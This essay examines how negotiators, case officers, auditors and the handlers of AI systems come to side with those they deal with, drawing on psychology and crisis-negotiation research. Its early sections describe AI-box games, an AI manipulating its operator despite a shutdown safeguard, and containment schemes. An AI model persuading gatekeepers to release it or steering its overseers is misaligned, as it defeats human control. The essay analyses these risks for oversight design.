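# Capture of Intermediaries: Negotiators, Case Officers, Diplomats and the Handlers of AI Systems

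## What an intermediary does, and when one has been captured

In a police siege, one officer talks to the person inside and another decides what the police will do. Suppose a man with a gun has shut himself in a shop with two employees. A negotiator phones him, finds out what he wants and tries to bring everyone out alive, while a tactical team waits outside. The field commander decides whether the team goes in and has ultimate responsibility for the whole response, according to a guide for commanders on the legal site UpCounsel. The commander has never spoken to the man, so most of what the commander knows about the man's mood, his demands and the chance that he will give up comes from the negotiator.

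Negotiators also have to negotiate with their own commanders. Hugh McGowan, formerly of the New York police, recalls in *Negotiation Under Extreme Pressure* that he expected the title of chief negotiator to let him pick his cases. His colleagues told him it meant that he would get to "negotiate with the chief", whom he calls the most dangerous person a negotiator has to deal with. *Negotiation Concepts for Commanders* describes FBI training for future crisis decision makers, who may otherwise interfere with a negotiation because they do not understand how it works.

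Other professions divide the work in the same way. An intelligence case officer meets a secret source, and headquarters decides how far to rely on that source. An ambassador deals daily with a foreign government, and ministers at home set the policy towards it. At an AI company, some people may work with a model every day while others decide whether to release, restrict or retrain it. The same terms apply in all these cases. The *subject* is the person, government or AI system that others will judge. The *intermediary* is in sustained contact with the subject and reports on it, but does not make the decisions about it. An intermediary who meets a secret source, or works with an AI system day to day, is usually called a *handler*. The *decider* is the person or body that rules on the subject and relies on the intermediary's reports. A *decision firewall* is a rule that bars deciders from direct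 contact with the subject.

Three more terms describe what can happen to the intermediary. *Rapport* is a working relation of trust that makes the subject willing to talk, and the job is hardly possible without some of it. *Identification* means that the intermediary comes to treat the subject's interests or standing as partly their own. *Capture* is identification strong enough to change what the intermediary reports or does in ways the evidence doesn't support. A negotiator may grow fond of the man in the shop and still tell the commander at once that the man has reloaded the gun. That negotiator identifies with the subject but remains a reliable source.

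### Why deciders keep their distance

A gunman may persuade a commander who talks to him directly, and nobody further back is then placed to notice. People worried that AI systems could do the same to their captors long before any system was worth confining. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) dates one version of this worry to 1993, when Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, suggested that a mind thinking millions of times faster than its captors could give them "helpful advice" that would also set it free.

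Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, later devised a game in which he played a confined AI and a volunteer played the gatekeeper, who would win ten dollars by refusing to let him out. According to *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, by the philosopher Stuart Armstrong, Yudkowsky persuaded the gatekeeper to release him in three out of five games, by argument alone.

Five games for ten dollars are weak evidence. The essay *What The Lord of the Rings Teaches Us About AI Alignment* points out that prison guards rarely let anyone go, even prisoners much cleverer than they are, and doubts that Yudkowsky could talk his way out of a real cell in a few hours. This is a good reason to distrust the success rate, but a weaker reason to let deciders talk with the subject, because prisons already largely separate contact from the power to decide. Guards have daily contact with prisoners,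 while courts and parole boards have the lawful power to release them.

Better controlled evidence comes from experiments on ordinary decisions. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial in which 233 people discussed financial or emotional decisions with an AI system. Manipulative systems shifted people's choices and preference ratings, and a system with only a simple manipulative objective could do as well as one equipped with established psychological strategies. *Import AI 414* (Clark, 2025) describes a study in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now several generations old, beat human persuaders at leading people to both correct and false answers. Participants in these experiments were not deciding the fate of the system they were talking to, so applying the results to people who do make that decision is an inference, though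 not a long one.

In theory, an AI system can capture its operator even if it obeys every order. *Human Control* (2023) models a system that first chooses whether to manipulate its human operator and then whether to shut down. The operator wants a shutdown half the time. Without manipulation, they ask for one exactly when they want it, but after manipulation they may fail to ask. A safeguard called utility indifference adjusts the system's reward so that it loses nothing by complying with a shutdown request. Under this safeguard, the system manipulates the operator and then complies with whatever they ask. The resulting utility is −1/4, no better than switching the system off at the start.

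Proposals for dealing with this have mostly concerned the channel. *Thinking Inside the Box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examines ways of controlling an "Oracle AI", a system that only answers questions. In his paper on the same subject, Armstrong writes that limiting the oracle to "yes", "no" or "undetermined" makes a campaign of persuasion take much longer, and that resetting it after every run prevents some long-term plans from getting started. He also does not rely solely on finding an incorruptible gatekeeper. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) makes the harsher assumption that at least one of the oracle's possible outputs would eventually lead to its release.

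These measures restrict what comes through the channel, while a decision firewall restricts who receives it. Later writing on AI safety describes something close to such a firewall, in which only a few designated staff talk to a newly trained model. Those staff cannot change either code or access permissions, and they may never transfer to posts that set the company's direction.

Nobody appears to have published a test of that scheme, or of any other decision firewall around an AI system. In Yudkowsky's games the same person listened and decided, so the games bear on whether deciders need protection but not on whether a firewall would provide it. In September 2026, Levy, Yang and Pelrine wrote in *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* that the literature had acknowledged the threat but not yet studied it systematically.

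### What the firewall leaves open

With a firewall in place the subject can no longer reach the decider. It can still reach the person the decider listens to.

The scheme with designated staff depends on the assumption that someone the AI has persuaded cannot persuade a colleague by similar means. That may well be true of unusual persuasion techniques, but an intermediary needs no special skill to influence the decider. The decider has asked for the reports, expects to act on them and usually has good reason to trust their author, so a slant in what the reports include or leave out can greatly affect the decision.

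The firewall also prevents the decider from forming a first-hand impression of the subject. A commander who had spoken to the gunman could compare the negotiator's account with their own impression, though perhaps a bad one. With the firewall, the decider is safer from the subject but relies more on the intermediary. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often intermediaries go wrong and how easily anyone can tell.

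### Over-rapport

Sociologists encountered the intermediary's half of the problem early, because fieldwork means getting close to people and then reporting on them to others. S. M. Miller named it in a 1952 note in the *American Sociological Review*, "The Participant Observer and 'Over-Rapport'". Miller had been studying the leaders of a local trade union, who came to trust him and told him delicate things about how the union worked. He then found he could not question their basic attitudes closely without risking the relationship, and he dropped some promising lines of inquiry.

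Miller's position was the same as a negotiator's, except that he reported to readers instead of a commander. Even if everything in his notes was true, his account could favour the leaders because of questions he never asked them.

Warnings like Miller's became standard advice and drew complaints. Thorne (1979), in *Political Activist as Participant Observer*, had studied the American draft resistance movement of the late 1960s while taking part in it. She lists Miller among those who caution against too much rapport, and objects that they all recommend moderate involvement, which understates how much field settings differ. She has a point, and it applies to other intermediaries too. A negotiator may have one night and a case officer ten years, so no single amount of closeness is right for both. It seems more useful to look for capture in an intermediary's reports than to measure how warm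 the relationship is.

The advice has not ended the older habit of treating rapport as a sign of good data. Rao (2026), in *The Problem with Rapport in Interview-Based Studies*, finds that interviewers still assume more contact brings more trust and more trust brings more honest answers. They also use "rapport" to mean ease, friendliness, trust or a sense of connection, so readers cannot tell what the relationship was, which they need to know to judge the findings. Rao also recalls that the sociologist Annette Lareau did not soften her account in her book on family life, and that one of the families in it read the book and asked her not to contact them again. An intermediary who expects to need the subject next week has a reason to soften the account to avoid being cut off in this way.

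### What resembles capture

An intermediary may send slanted or mistaken reports for reasons other than identification, and may also send favourable reports that are correct. The remedies differ, so it matters which case the decider is dealing with.

Capture differs from bribery and coercion in that a captured intermediary believes their own slanted reports, while someone who slants reports for money, or because the subject has threatened their family, knows that they are slanted. A check of bank accounts may catch a bribe, but it will find nothing on a person who has sincerely come to side with the subject. Some cases are borderline. Armstrong imagines an AI system that offers an altruistic gatekeeper a world without poverty or disease. A gatekeeper who accepts has made a bargain, but gains nothing privately and may not care about the system at all.

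Defence lawyers argue for their clients, and nobody thinks the clients have captured them. The court knows whose side the lawyer is on and also hears an opponent. A captured intermediary misleads because the decision-maker assumes the report is neutral. Police negotiation is more complicated, because part of the negotiator's assigned job is to argue with the commander. A negotiator who presses for another two hours may only be defending the method, which the FBI's course is meant to help commanders understand. The same request would be a sign of capture if it rested only on the negotiator's wish to protect the man they are talking to from an assault.

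A subject who lies well can deceive an honest intermediary without capturing them. The intermediary's judgement may be sound even though the evidence is bad, and a stranger with the same evidence would have believed it too. The difference tends to show when the lie is disproved, because a deceived intermediary corrects the report while a captured one finds reasons to dismiss the disproof. Deception and capture can also occur together, since an intermediary who likes a source may check the source's story less carefully.

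A change of mind for good reasons is the hardest thing to tell from capture, because contact is also how intermediaries learn. A negotiator might begin the night convinced that the man in the shop will shoot and six hours later believe that he will not. Capture could produce the same shift in the man's favour, but the new view may be correct. Since the direction is the same either way, the change has to be judged by whether the evidence supports one of that size.

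### The independent-reader test

The definition of capture gives us a working test, which is whether a competent reader of the same record who had never met the subject would reach the same view. To run it, someone gathers the material the intermediary relied on (transcripts, notes, logs), removes the intermediary's conclusions, and gives the rest to a person with the same training. That person answers the decider's question, and someone compares the answer with the intermediary's.

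Brancati notes in *Social Scientific Research* that researchers who spend months in refugee camps may grow to care deeply about the refugees and overlook bad conduct among them, including crimes against other refugees, which might make governments less willing to admit more. Here the refugees are the subject, the researcher is the intermediary and the government is the decider. Suppose the researcher's field notes mention several assaults by camp residents on their neighbours, but the report to the government describes the camp as peaceful. A second researcher using only those notes would almost certainly mention the assaults. Capture is the most likely explanation for the omission unless the first researcher can point to something in the notes that explains it, such as a record that the attackers have since left the camp.

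The test also works in the other direction. Brancati adds that researchers who have been victims of crime in a camp may exaggerate the threat that refugees pose. The second reader would then find the notes milder than the report. A government would want to know about this just as much, although it isn't capture.

However, a disagreement between the two readers does not settle whether the intermediary has been captured, because the intermediary may know things that are not in any record. A negotiator hears a voice go flat and knows from the previous five hours what that means. *Humanitarians as Negotiators* describes a field team that had to negotiate the transport of staff and supplies to treat patients. The operation suffered when a new negotiator took over, although the interests, the balance of power and the cultural distance between the sides had not changed. The case is more about negotiating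 skill than accurate reporting, but it suggests that some of what an experienced intermediary offers is lost when that person leaves. A report that drew on such knowledge would look like a captured one under the independent-reader test.

A second reader's agreement with the intermediary can also mislead, because the intermediary usually writes the record and capture may have shaped it. A second reader would have found nothing wrong with Miller's notes on the union leaders, since they didn't show which questions he had dropped. A subject who fooled the intermediary may also fool the reader through the same documents. With an AI system, much of the record consists of the system's own words, so anyone who reads the full transcripts has had some contact with it. The reader should therefore be someone other than the person making the decision.

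When an intermediary responds to a failed test by saying that one would have to know the subject, the decider can ask for a prediction. A negotiator might predict, for example, that a hostage-taker will release one employee if his brother calls, which the decider can check within the hour. Some knowledge of the subject cannot be stated as a prediction. The decider may then resort to *discounting*, which means giving a report less weight because its author seems captured. If the author was right, the decider loses the knowledge that the intermediary was there to provide.

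## How sustained contact produces identification

Psychologists have seldom run experiments on hostage negotiators or case officers. Most of the controlled evidence on how people come to side with someone they deal with comes from students, and most of the field evidence comes from auditors and bank supervisors. A typical study isolates one part of an intermediary's job, such as seeing the same face repeatedly or having to argue one party's case, and no study covers the whole job.

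### Liking and familiarity

Seeing something repeatedly is enough to make people like it a little more. In *Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure*, Robert Zajonc (1968) showed students nonsense words, characters that resembled Chinese, and yearbook photographs of men they did not know, each from 0 to 25 times. The students then guessed how favourable a word's meaning was, or how much they would like the man in the photograph, and their ratings rose with the number of exposures.

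Montoya and colleagues (2017) pooled later experiments and found that liking rises at first with repeated exposure, then declines. Looking at a photograph also differs greatly from spending six hours on the phone with an armed man. Exposure may help explain why a negotiator stops finding the man strange, but it does little to explain why the negotiator would play down a threat.

*A Meta-Analytic Test of Intergroup Contact Theory* (Pettigrew and Tropp, 2006) combined 515 studies and found that people with more contact with another social group tended to be less prejudiced against it. The average correlation was about −0.21, so contact accounted for roughly 4 per cent of the variation in prejudice. Tolerant people may seek out contact, which would produce a correlation even if contact had no effect. Paluck, Green and Green (2019) therefore looked only at experiments that assigned contact at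 random and measured attitudes at least a day later, and found just 27. Contact still reduced prejudice on average in these experiments, though less so where the groups differed by race or ethnicity.

Less prejudice is a good thing, and a negotiator who starts out despising the man in the shop probably reports on him badly. But the way contact changes attitudes matters for capture. In a second meta-analysis, Pettigrew and Tropp (2008) compared the effects of learning about the other group, feeling less anxious around it and feeling empathy for it, and found that knowledge mattered least. If that carries over, an intermediary who has warmed to a subject will probably credit what they have learned, when much of the change came from feeling at ease. They could still be right about the subject, but their own explanation for the change isn't good evidence.

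### Saying and believing

People adjust what they say to suit a listener, and then come to believe the adjusted version. In *"Saying Is Believing"*, E. Tory Higgins and William Rholes (1978) gave students an ambiguous description of a man, whose behaviour could seem persistent or stubborn, for example. Each student had to describe the man to someone who supposedly liked or disliked him. The students slanted their messages towards that person's view, and their memories and impressions of the man later shifted in the same direction. Students who expected to write a message but never did showed no such shift, so writing the message seems to have caused it.

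An intermediary tailors what he says to two opposed audiences. The negotiator tells the gunman that anyone in his position would be angry, then tells a sceptical commander that the gunman is volatile. Higgins and Rholes's result predicts that each conversation will affect the negotiator's own view of the gunman, but not which will affect it more. If time alone decided this, the conversations with the gunman would have the stronger effect, because they take up more hours.

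In later experiments by Echterhoff, Higgins and colleagues (2008), people adapted a message to suit their listener. Their memories shifted toward what they had said when they did this to reach a shared understanding, but not when they did it for other reasons, such as earning a reward. A negotiator who uses sympathetic phrases as a technique may therefore be less likely to identify with the other side than one who means them. But the sincere negotiator may also be more effective, since people in a crisis can often tell whether sympathy is real.

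### Taking a side

Much of an intermediary's work is presenting the subject's case, although nobody formally appoints the intermediary to the subject's side. A negotiator relays and explains demands, and an ambassador explains the host government's actions. Lawyers argue other people's cases for a living, and experiments on law students provide the best controlled evidence of how arguing a case affects what the arguer believes.

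Practising lawyers tend to overrate their clients' chances, but they also choose their clients, so they may be taking cases they already overrate. Eigen and Listokin (2012), in *Do Lawyers Really Believe Their Own Hype, and Should They?*, avoided this problem by studying moot court competitions at four American law schools, where students argue a set case for a side they did not pick. After the contest, the students overwhelmingly thought the legal merits favoured their assigned side. Eigen and Listokin also found that overconfident students argued worse, as judged by their legal writing instructors. This is some evidence against the idea that an intermediary has to believe in the subject to do the job well, although weaker students may have been worse at both arguing and judging the merits.

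Those students had put in a median of more than 30 hours over several weeks. In *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, Spamann (2020) tested whether the same thing happens in the first hour. He ran a classroom exercise with 391 students in six semesters at two leading law schools. In each group of three, one student argued for the US government in an insider-trading case, one argued for the defendant, and one played a Supreme Court justice. In most semesters they had 15 to 30 minutes to read a short file and ten minutes to argue. Then they filled in an anonymous survey on who would really win.

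About half of the students who had argued for the government predicted a government win, compared with a fifth of those who had argued for the defendant and 40 per cent of the justices. In one semester, students learned their side five days ahead, and the gap was 29 points, nearly the same as the 31 points among students who learned it in class and got no reminder to be neutral. Semesters differ in other ways and the margins of error are wide, so this doesn't prove that time makes no difference. But rotating intermediaries every year or two would come far too late to prevent this effect.

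The students were also no longer advocates when they answered, and had nothing to gain from a slanted prediction. Spamann takes the persistence of the bias as a sign that it comes from how people fit evidence together rather than from wanting their side to win. An intermediary could therefore honestly tell a decider that they have no stake in the outcome and still give a slanted report.

Spamann cautions that only the 30-point gap between randomly formed groups of students shows bias. No single prediction can, because nobody knows the true odds. The gap is also consistent with 70 per cent of the students having no bias. A decider with one negotiator has no comparison group, and can't infer from such an average that this negotiator has drifted.

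#### Whether the role comes before the evidence

Babcock, Loewenstein, Issacharoff and Camerer (1995) tested whether it matters when people learn which side they are on. Pairs of subjects read the same 27 pages about a Texas case in which a motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. They predicted what a judge had awarded, said what settlement would be fair, and then had 30 minutes to settle, with legal fees mounting every five minutes (Autor 2006, *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*). Some learned whether they were plaintiff or defendant before they read the file, and others learned only after giving their estimates, just before bargaining. Among pairs who knew their roles from the start, 28 per cent failed to settle, against 6 per cent of the others.

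The proposed explanation is that people find it easier to slant their reading of evidence than to revise a fair estimate they have already made. An earlier experiment with the same case fits this explanation. *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers' Judgmental Biases in Client Representation* (Stark and Milyavsky, 2019) reports that the plaintiffs in that experiment predicted an award $14,527 higher than the defendants did, when the actual award was $30,560. Each side also remembered more of the arguments that favoured it.

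In *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated the 1995 experiment in a computer laboratory and found a much smaller timing effect. Knowing one's role early again made settlement less frequent, but their Bayesian analysis ended up assigning most of the credibility to there being no effect. They still call the replication a success because the effect ran in the same direction. They also found that biased weighing of the legal arguments accounted for the whole effect on settlement. It seems fair to accept this mechanism while distrusting the original figures of 28 and 6 per cent.

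If the order does matter, an intermediary with an hour or so to spare should read the file, then write and date an assessment before first speaking to the subject. This record also makes a later change of view easier to examine.

#### Bias against the subject

Assigned roles can also turn people against a subject. In an experiment by Kassin, Goldstein and Savitsky that Autor describes, students played detectives questioning a suspect about a mock theft. Some heard beforehand that 80 per cent of suspects were guilty, and others that 20 per cent were. Those who expected guilt were more inclined to see it afterwards. Other people then listened to tapes of the interviews without knowing what the questioner had expected. They judged 40 per cent of suspects guilty when the questioner had expected guilt and 30 per cent when the questioner had expected innocence. The difference falls just short of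 statistical significance. If it is real, it is a problem for the independent-reader test, because the questioner's expectations had affected the recording itself, through the questions and the way suspects responded.

Talking to the other party can reduce one-sidedness too. Thompson and Loewenstein (1992), in *Egocentric interpretations of fairness*, had students bargain over a simulated labour dispute in which failure to agree led to a costly strike. The two sides' views of a fair outcome were closer after they met than before. Similarly, an intermediary who begins on the decider's side and moves towards the subject may be losing an earlier bias, which probably accounts for some of what looks like capture.

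### A career that depends on the subject

A handler gets the credit when a source produces good intelligence, and has wasted years if the source turns out to be worthless. The FBI's source Katrina Leung and the British army's agent Stakeknife, both discussed later, had people around them with a large stake in their value. This mechanism is plausible, but it has the least experimental support of the four.

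The closest research is on people who move between banks and their supervisors. Colonnello, Koetter and colleagues (2022) describe a steady flow of such moves at every level of seniority. Researchers have mostly studied supervisors who hope for a job at a bank, because they have an obvious motive to be lenient. The evidence for that motive is mixed. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014) traced the careers of American bank regulators and found that more left for the private sector when enforcement was intense. This is more consistent with banks hiring people who understand tough rules than with banks rewarding leniency.

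A bank might one day hire a friendly regulator, but a secret source has no job to offer its handler. The handler's reward comes from their own service, which promotes people for running valuable sources. The service could in principle change this incentive, for instance by giving as much credit for exposing a bad source as for recruiting a good one.

Paying people to be accurate may not be enough, however. Stark and Milyavsky cite an experiment by Engel and Glöckner in which students played the prosecution or defence in a simulated criminal case. Offering them 100 euros to predict the court's ruling correctly did not reduce their bias. That makes sense if people don't know they are biased, because a reward can't help them correct an error they can't find.

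### Auditors and bank supervisors

Auditors spend weeks or months a year inside a client company, often for many years, and have to say whether its accounts are sound. Michael Bamber and Venkataraman Iyer surveyed 252 practising auditors for *Auditors' Identification with Their Clients and Its Effect on Auditors' Objectivity* (2007). They measured how strongly each auditor identified with a particular client and asked how likely the auditor was to give way in a dispute over the accounts. Auditors who identified more with the client were more likely to accept its position. More experienced auditors, and those who identified strongly with their profession, were less likely to do so.

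A survey can't show whether feeling close to a client makes an auditor give way. An auditor may give way often and then feel close to the client, or may feel close because the client keeps good books. *The Effects of Client Identity Strength and Professional Identity Salience on Auditor Judgments* (Tim Bauer, 2015) tested this with experiments. Auditors with a stronger sense of shared identity with a client agreed more with the client's preferred accounting, and reminding them of their professional identity reduced this. The auditors were judging a case on paper, with no real client who might be hurt or angry, but the results show that identification can change a professional judgement.

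Veltrop and de Haan (2014), in *I just cannot get you out of my head*, looked for the same pattern among bank supervisors by surveying staff at two Dutch supervisory institutions. About half of Dutch financial supervisors come from the industry, because the authorities need people who understand its complicated products. Supervisors who had worked in finance identified with it more, and those who identified with it more did their supervisory job less well, though a strong professional identity curbed the effect.

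Their explanation draws on social identity theory, which holds that people base part of their identity on the groups they belong to. People value belonging more when the group has high status, when they resemble its ideal member, and when they behave as the group expects. A supervisor can therefore absorb the industry's view of what is reasonable without a bribe or a job offer. As with the auditors, a survey can't rule out other explanations, and people who went into finance may already have been sympathetic to it.

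Veltrop and de Haan also report a list by the legal scholar James Kwak of circumstances in which this sort of capture is most likely:

- the regulators resemble the people they regulate;
- the industry has a social purpose that regulators can share;
- it has high social, cultural or intellectual status;
- the two sides have many social connections;
- the issues are technically complex.

An ambassador in an admired capital meets nearly all of these conditions. A police negotiator talking to a stranger with a gun meets almost none, which suggests that borrowed prestige is not what draws negotiators towards such people. People who work with an advanced AI system would meet at least the conditions on status and complexity. Experiments on attachment to such systems give more direct evidence.

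Auditors and supervisors judge the subject themselves. An auditor signs an opinion on the accounts, and a supervisor can push for a penalty or let a breach go. Intermediaries do not make such decisions, so applying these studies to them is an inference. Its strength depends on how having no power to decide affects a person.

### Whether it helps to have no power to decide

There is a reasonable argument that having the negotiator recommend and the commander decide makes capture more likely. A commander who grows fond of the gunman and holds back the tactical team will have to answer for it if an employee dies. A negotiator who urged the delay carries less of the blame and can tell himself that the commander was free to refuse, so he risks less by sympathizing. He also never has to give the order, which would force him to weigh the interests of the two employees against those of the man holding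 them.

The opposite argument is that subjects have less reason to try to influence people who can't grant them anything. Lobbyists do seem to target people with power. In *Captured by financial institutions?*, Mosk (2021) uses records of lobby meetings to show that financial firms and their trade associations have substantial access to policymakers at the European Commission. Veltrop and de Haan point out that many countries made their supervisors independent to protect them from politicians, which gave the industry more reason to direct its efforts at the supervisors.

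A decision firewall weakens this second argument because it leaves the intermediary as the subject's best route to the decider. Lack of power then protects the intermediary only while the subject doesn't understand how the decision is made, or doesn't care. Most of the mechanisms above also don't require the subject to court the intermediary. For example, neither the men in Zajonc's photographs nor the insider trader in Spamann's classroom was trying to please anyone.

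Evidence for the first argument is indirect. Spamann's justices, who had the deciding role, held views between those of the two advocates. But they also heard both sides and argued for neither, so their power to decide may not be the reason. Stark and Milyavsky found that law students with a high "need for closure", a preference for a firm answer over uncertainty, showed more bias towards their assigned side. Earlier research found that being accountable to others lowers that need. If having no decision to answer for makes a person feel less accountable, it should make bias worse. That conclusion takes two steps of inference, and an employer can prevent this effect by holding the intermediary accountable for the accuracy of reports instead of for the outcome.

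No experiment appears to have held contact constant while varying whether the person had the power to decide. Based on the available evidence, lacking that power probably makes capture somewhat more likely, especially for intermediaries behind a firewall. Withholding it could still be the better arrangement, because a captured intermediary's bias affects the decision only if someone else accepts it, whereas a captured decision-maker acts on it directly.

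### What raises or lowers the risk

Telling people about the problem does very little. Half the students in the last two semesters of Spamann's exercise read a reminder that they were now stepping out of the advocate's role and should answer as neutral observers. The gap between the sides was 26 points with the reminder and 31 for in-class students without it, but the margin of error is too wide to tell whether the reminder had a useful effect or none. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) recall in *Creating Convergence* that, in their earlier work, informing bargainers about the bias changed neither its size nor the rate of settlement. Bargainers who had heard about the bias expected it in their opponents but thought themselves immune.

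Mosk nevertheless calls awareness of capture one of the most important remedies for policymakers. Both views could be right, since a handler who knows about capture will most likely keep trusting their own judgement, but a controller who knows about it can have someone else read the file.

Asking people to consider the weaknesses of their own side has worked better. Babcock and colleagues used the motorcycle case again with 98 business students in 49 pairs. Half the pairs had to write down the weaknesses of their own side before they made their estimates. In those pairs, the plaintiff's prediction of the award exceeded the defendant's by $4,676 on average, compared with $21,783 in the other pairs. Only 4 per cent of them failed to settle, compared with 35 per cent of the others. Stark and Milyavsky, who had the original materials, quote a longer version of the instructions, which also told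 students that plaintiffs' answers were typically $20,000 higher than defendants'. Some students may have adjusted their figures in response, though a warning alone had not worked before.

Stark and Milyavsky removed the sentence they thought too suggestive and repeated the exercise with 468 law students at twelve schools, who played lawyers for one side instead of the parties themselves. Listing weaknesses again made predictions of the judge's award less biased, even among students with a high need for closure, but it did not reduce the bias in what they considered a *fair* settlement. If intermediaries respond the same way, a negotiator who has listed reasons to doubt the gunman's good faith will better forecast whether he will surrender, but may still feel as strongly as before that the gunman deserves another two hours. Deciders would do well to ask for the forecast and the recommendation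 separately, and to rely more on the forecast.

Stark and Milyavsky report that the exercise failed in one test, when researchers tried it on practising lawyers with real cases. Those researchers suggested that people with more invested in the outcome resist it more. Intermediaries resemble the practising lawyers more than the students, and a case officer who has run a source for ten years has even more invested. The list may be most useful early on, before the intermediary has much to defend.

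It is less clear whether experience protects intermediaries. Bamber and Iyer's senior auditors were less pliable than junior ones. But a study of some 2,000 California civil trials, which Stark and Milyavsky summarise, found that lawyers with more years in practice were no better at knowing when to accept a settlement. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, also report slanted views of fairness among Pennsylvania teachers' unions and school boards bargaining over real contracts, although negotiators have reason to exaggerate what they think is fair. Babcock and colleagues suggest that practice might not help because, to learn from experience, a lawyer would have to lose repeatedly by more than expected and then blame their own judgement instead of unfair judges. An intermediary whom headquarters keeps overruling can just as easily conclude that headquarters doesn't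 understand the subject.

A competing professional identity is the only protection against identifying with the subject that appeared in the survey of auditors, the survey of bank supervisors and Bauer's experiments. It presumably requires a profession with its own standards and colleagues who care about them. Police negotiators and diplomats have this, but someone recently hired to work with an AI model may not.

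Working conditions matter as well. Stark and Milyavsky note that time pressure, noise and mental fatigue all raise the need for closure, and that people with a high need for it seize on the first account they hear and hold on to it. In a siege, a tired negotiator with a commander waiting usually gets the first full account from the gunman. A relief negotiator who reads the log and writes down a view before picking up the phone will at least have seen the evidence in a different order.

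## Keeping the decision away from the person who builds rapport: crisis negotiators

Modern police negotiation developed after a siege in which too many people tried to negotiate. In January 1973 four gunmen held eight hostages for 47 hours in John & Al's, a sporting goods shop in Brooklyn. The New York police had been working on a hostage plan since the attack on Israeli athletes at the Munich Olympics four months earlier, but the plan didn't specify who should speak to hostage-takers. Louden (2019), who once led the city's negotiators, recounts that a wide variety of police officers and civilians tried to talk to the gunmen, mostly without success. All the hostages survived. By April the department had chosen a team of detectives and trained them for four weeks.

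Harvey Schlossberg, a detective with a doctorate in psychology, and Lieutenant Frank Bolz built up the new team. Schlossberg called the method "dynamic inactivity", meaning that the police seem to be doing nothing while they prepare to use force and look for a way to avoid it. Bolz (1982), in *Hostage Negotiations*, describes a plan that gave patrol officers, tactical specialists and detectives separate duties, so that nobody would act impulsively or out of step with the others. At first, this separation seems to have been meant more to control the police than to guard against a negotiator changing sides.

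### How a demand reaches the commander

G. Wayne Fuselier, an air force psychologist, set out what became a standard arrangement in the July issue of the FBI Law Enforcement Bulletin (1981). When the man in the shop takes his two hostages, patrol officers seal off the area, and a commander, a tactical team and a negotiation team come to the scene. The negotiation team has four members:

- The primary negotiator does all the talking with the hostage-taker.
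- The secondary negotiator, or coach, listens in, keeps a log, passes on new information and stands ready to take over.
- A psychologist assesses the state of both the hostage-taker and the negotiator, but never joins the conversation.
- The team leader assigns these roles, supervises the others and is their link to the commander.

Nelson (2009), in *A Team Approach to Crisis Negotiation*, recommends a team of five, including one person who only keeps the log and another who gathers facts from relatives and witnesses. Grubb (2021), in *Understanding the Communication Dynamics Inherent to Police Hostage and Crisis Negotiation*, reports that a full British team has a leader and four negotiators, but that most incidents get only two.

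According to Police1's *Hostage negotiations*, negotiators usually talk to the hostage-taker by telephone, sometimes on a phone that the police deliver with its own dedicated line. The police may also take over his existing line, deliberately preventing him from calling anyone else. In *Negotiation Under Extreme Pressure*, Hugh McGowan explains that this stops him performing for an audience and leaves the negotiator as the only person he deals with.

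Suppose the man now demands $500,000 and a car within 30 minutes. Following Fuselier's advice, the negotiator repeats this back more softly, as a wish for some money and transport as soon as possible, and promises to start working on it without agreeing to a deadline. The coach logs the demand. The team leader takes it to the commander, who sits somewhere quiet with no more than three advisers: a deputy, the team leader and the head of the tactical team. The team leader describes the man's mood and how the talks are going, and the tactical leader describes how ready the officers are and how likely an assault is to succeed. The commander decides, and the team leader takes the answer back to the negotiator.

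If the answer is no, the negotiator tells the hostage-taker that the bosses wouldn't agree and offers no alternative, so he has to think of one himself. If the answer is yes, the negotiator asks for something in return. Fuselier mentions documented cases in which a hostage-taker released someone in exchange for one cigarette.

A demand passes through two people before it reaches the commander, and the negotiator has already restated it in milder words for the man who made it. If the milder version reaches the commander, he will underestimate how insistent the man is, which is one reason to have the coach write down the original words.

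In June 2007 Nelson negotiated without a team for twelve hours with a man in Jonesboro, Arkansas, who was holding his estranged wife at gunpoint. After five hours, exhausted, he asked a crime scene technician to keep the log. The technician saw no need for notes because the calls were being taped. Two hours later, Nelson tried to look up when he had last spoken to the hostage and found that the log had stopped. In the morning the police cut off the utilities and used tear gas, and the man killed his wife and himself. Better notes might not have saved her, but for two hours neither Nelson nor anyone he reported to had a written record to check his impressions against.

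The coach offers some protection against a negotiator's errors because he hears the same conversation with less to do. But he also shapes it, and Grubb describes research by Stokoe and Sikveland, who analysed recordings of real negotiations and found that some of the coach's suggestions moved the talks forward while others disrupted them. After several hours of listening and passing notes, a coach has also had a good deal of contact with the subject, so he is not the stranger needed for the independent-reader test.

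The psychologist is a little further away, but Fuselier mainly asks him to listen for signs of strain in the negotiator, such as a tense voice, faster speech or curt remarks. He could easily miss that the negotiator is identifying with the man in the shop, because a negotiator who is growing fond of someone may well sound calmer as the night goes on.

### Closeness as a tool of the job

*Assessment of Hostage Situations and Their Perpetrators* (Ireland, 2017) describes the FBI's Behavioral Influence Stairway Model, the best-known account of what the negotiator is trying to do. In the model, each step depends on the ones below it.

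The lowest step is active listening. The negotiator lets the man talk, asks open questions and shows that he has understood, so that the man calms down enough to think. The next step is empathy, when the negotiator shows that he understands how the situation looks from inside the shop. If the man feels understood, he may begin to trust the negotiator, which is the third step, rapport. The negotiator has much influence only after that, and he uses it to suggest a way out. The last step is behavioural change, when the man puts down the gun and comes out. The negotiator keeps listening throughout, and may move quickly or skip a step.

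Earlier approaches focused on finding out what the hostage-taker wanted and solving that problem. Ireland thinks this can rush people and miss their underlying concern. A man who has taken his child hostage and demands more visits may be angry that his former partner makes all the decisions. If so, promising him more visits would show that nobody had listened.

Many sieges give negotiators reason to feel this sort of sympathy. DeFilippo, an FBI negotiator who took part in the conversation with McGowan, says that most incidents involve "people with problems", such as a suicidal man or a husband in a family dispute, and that interrupted robberies are rare. A negotiator who listens to such a person for ten hours may come to feel sorry for them.

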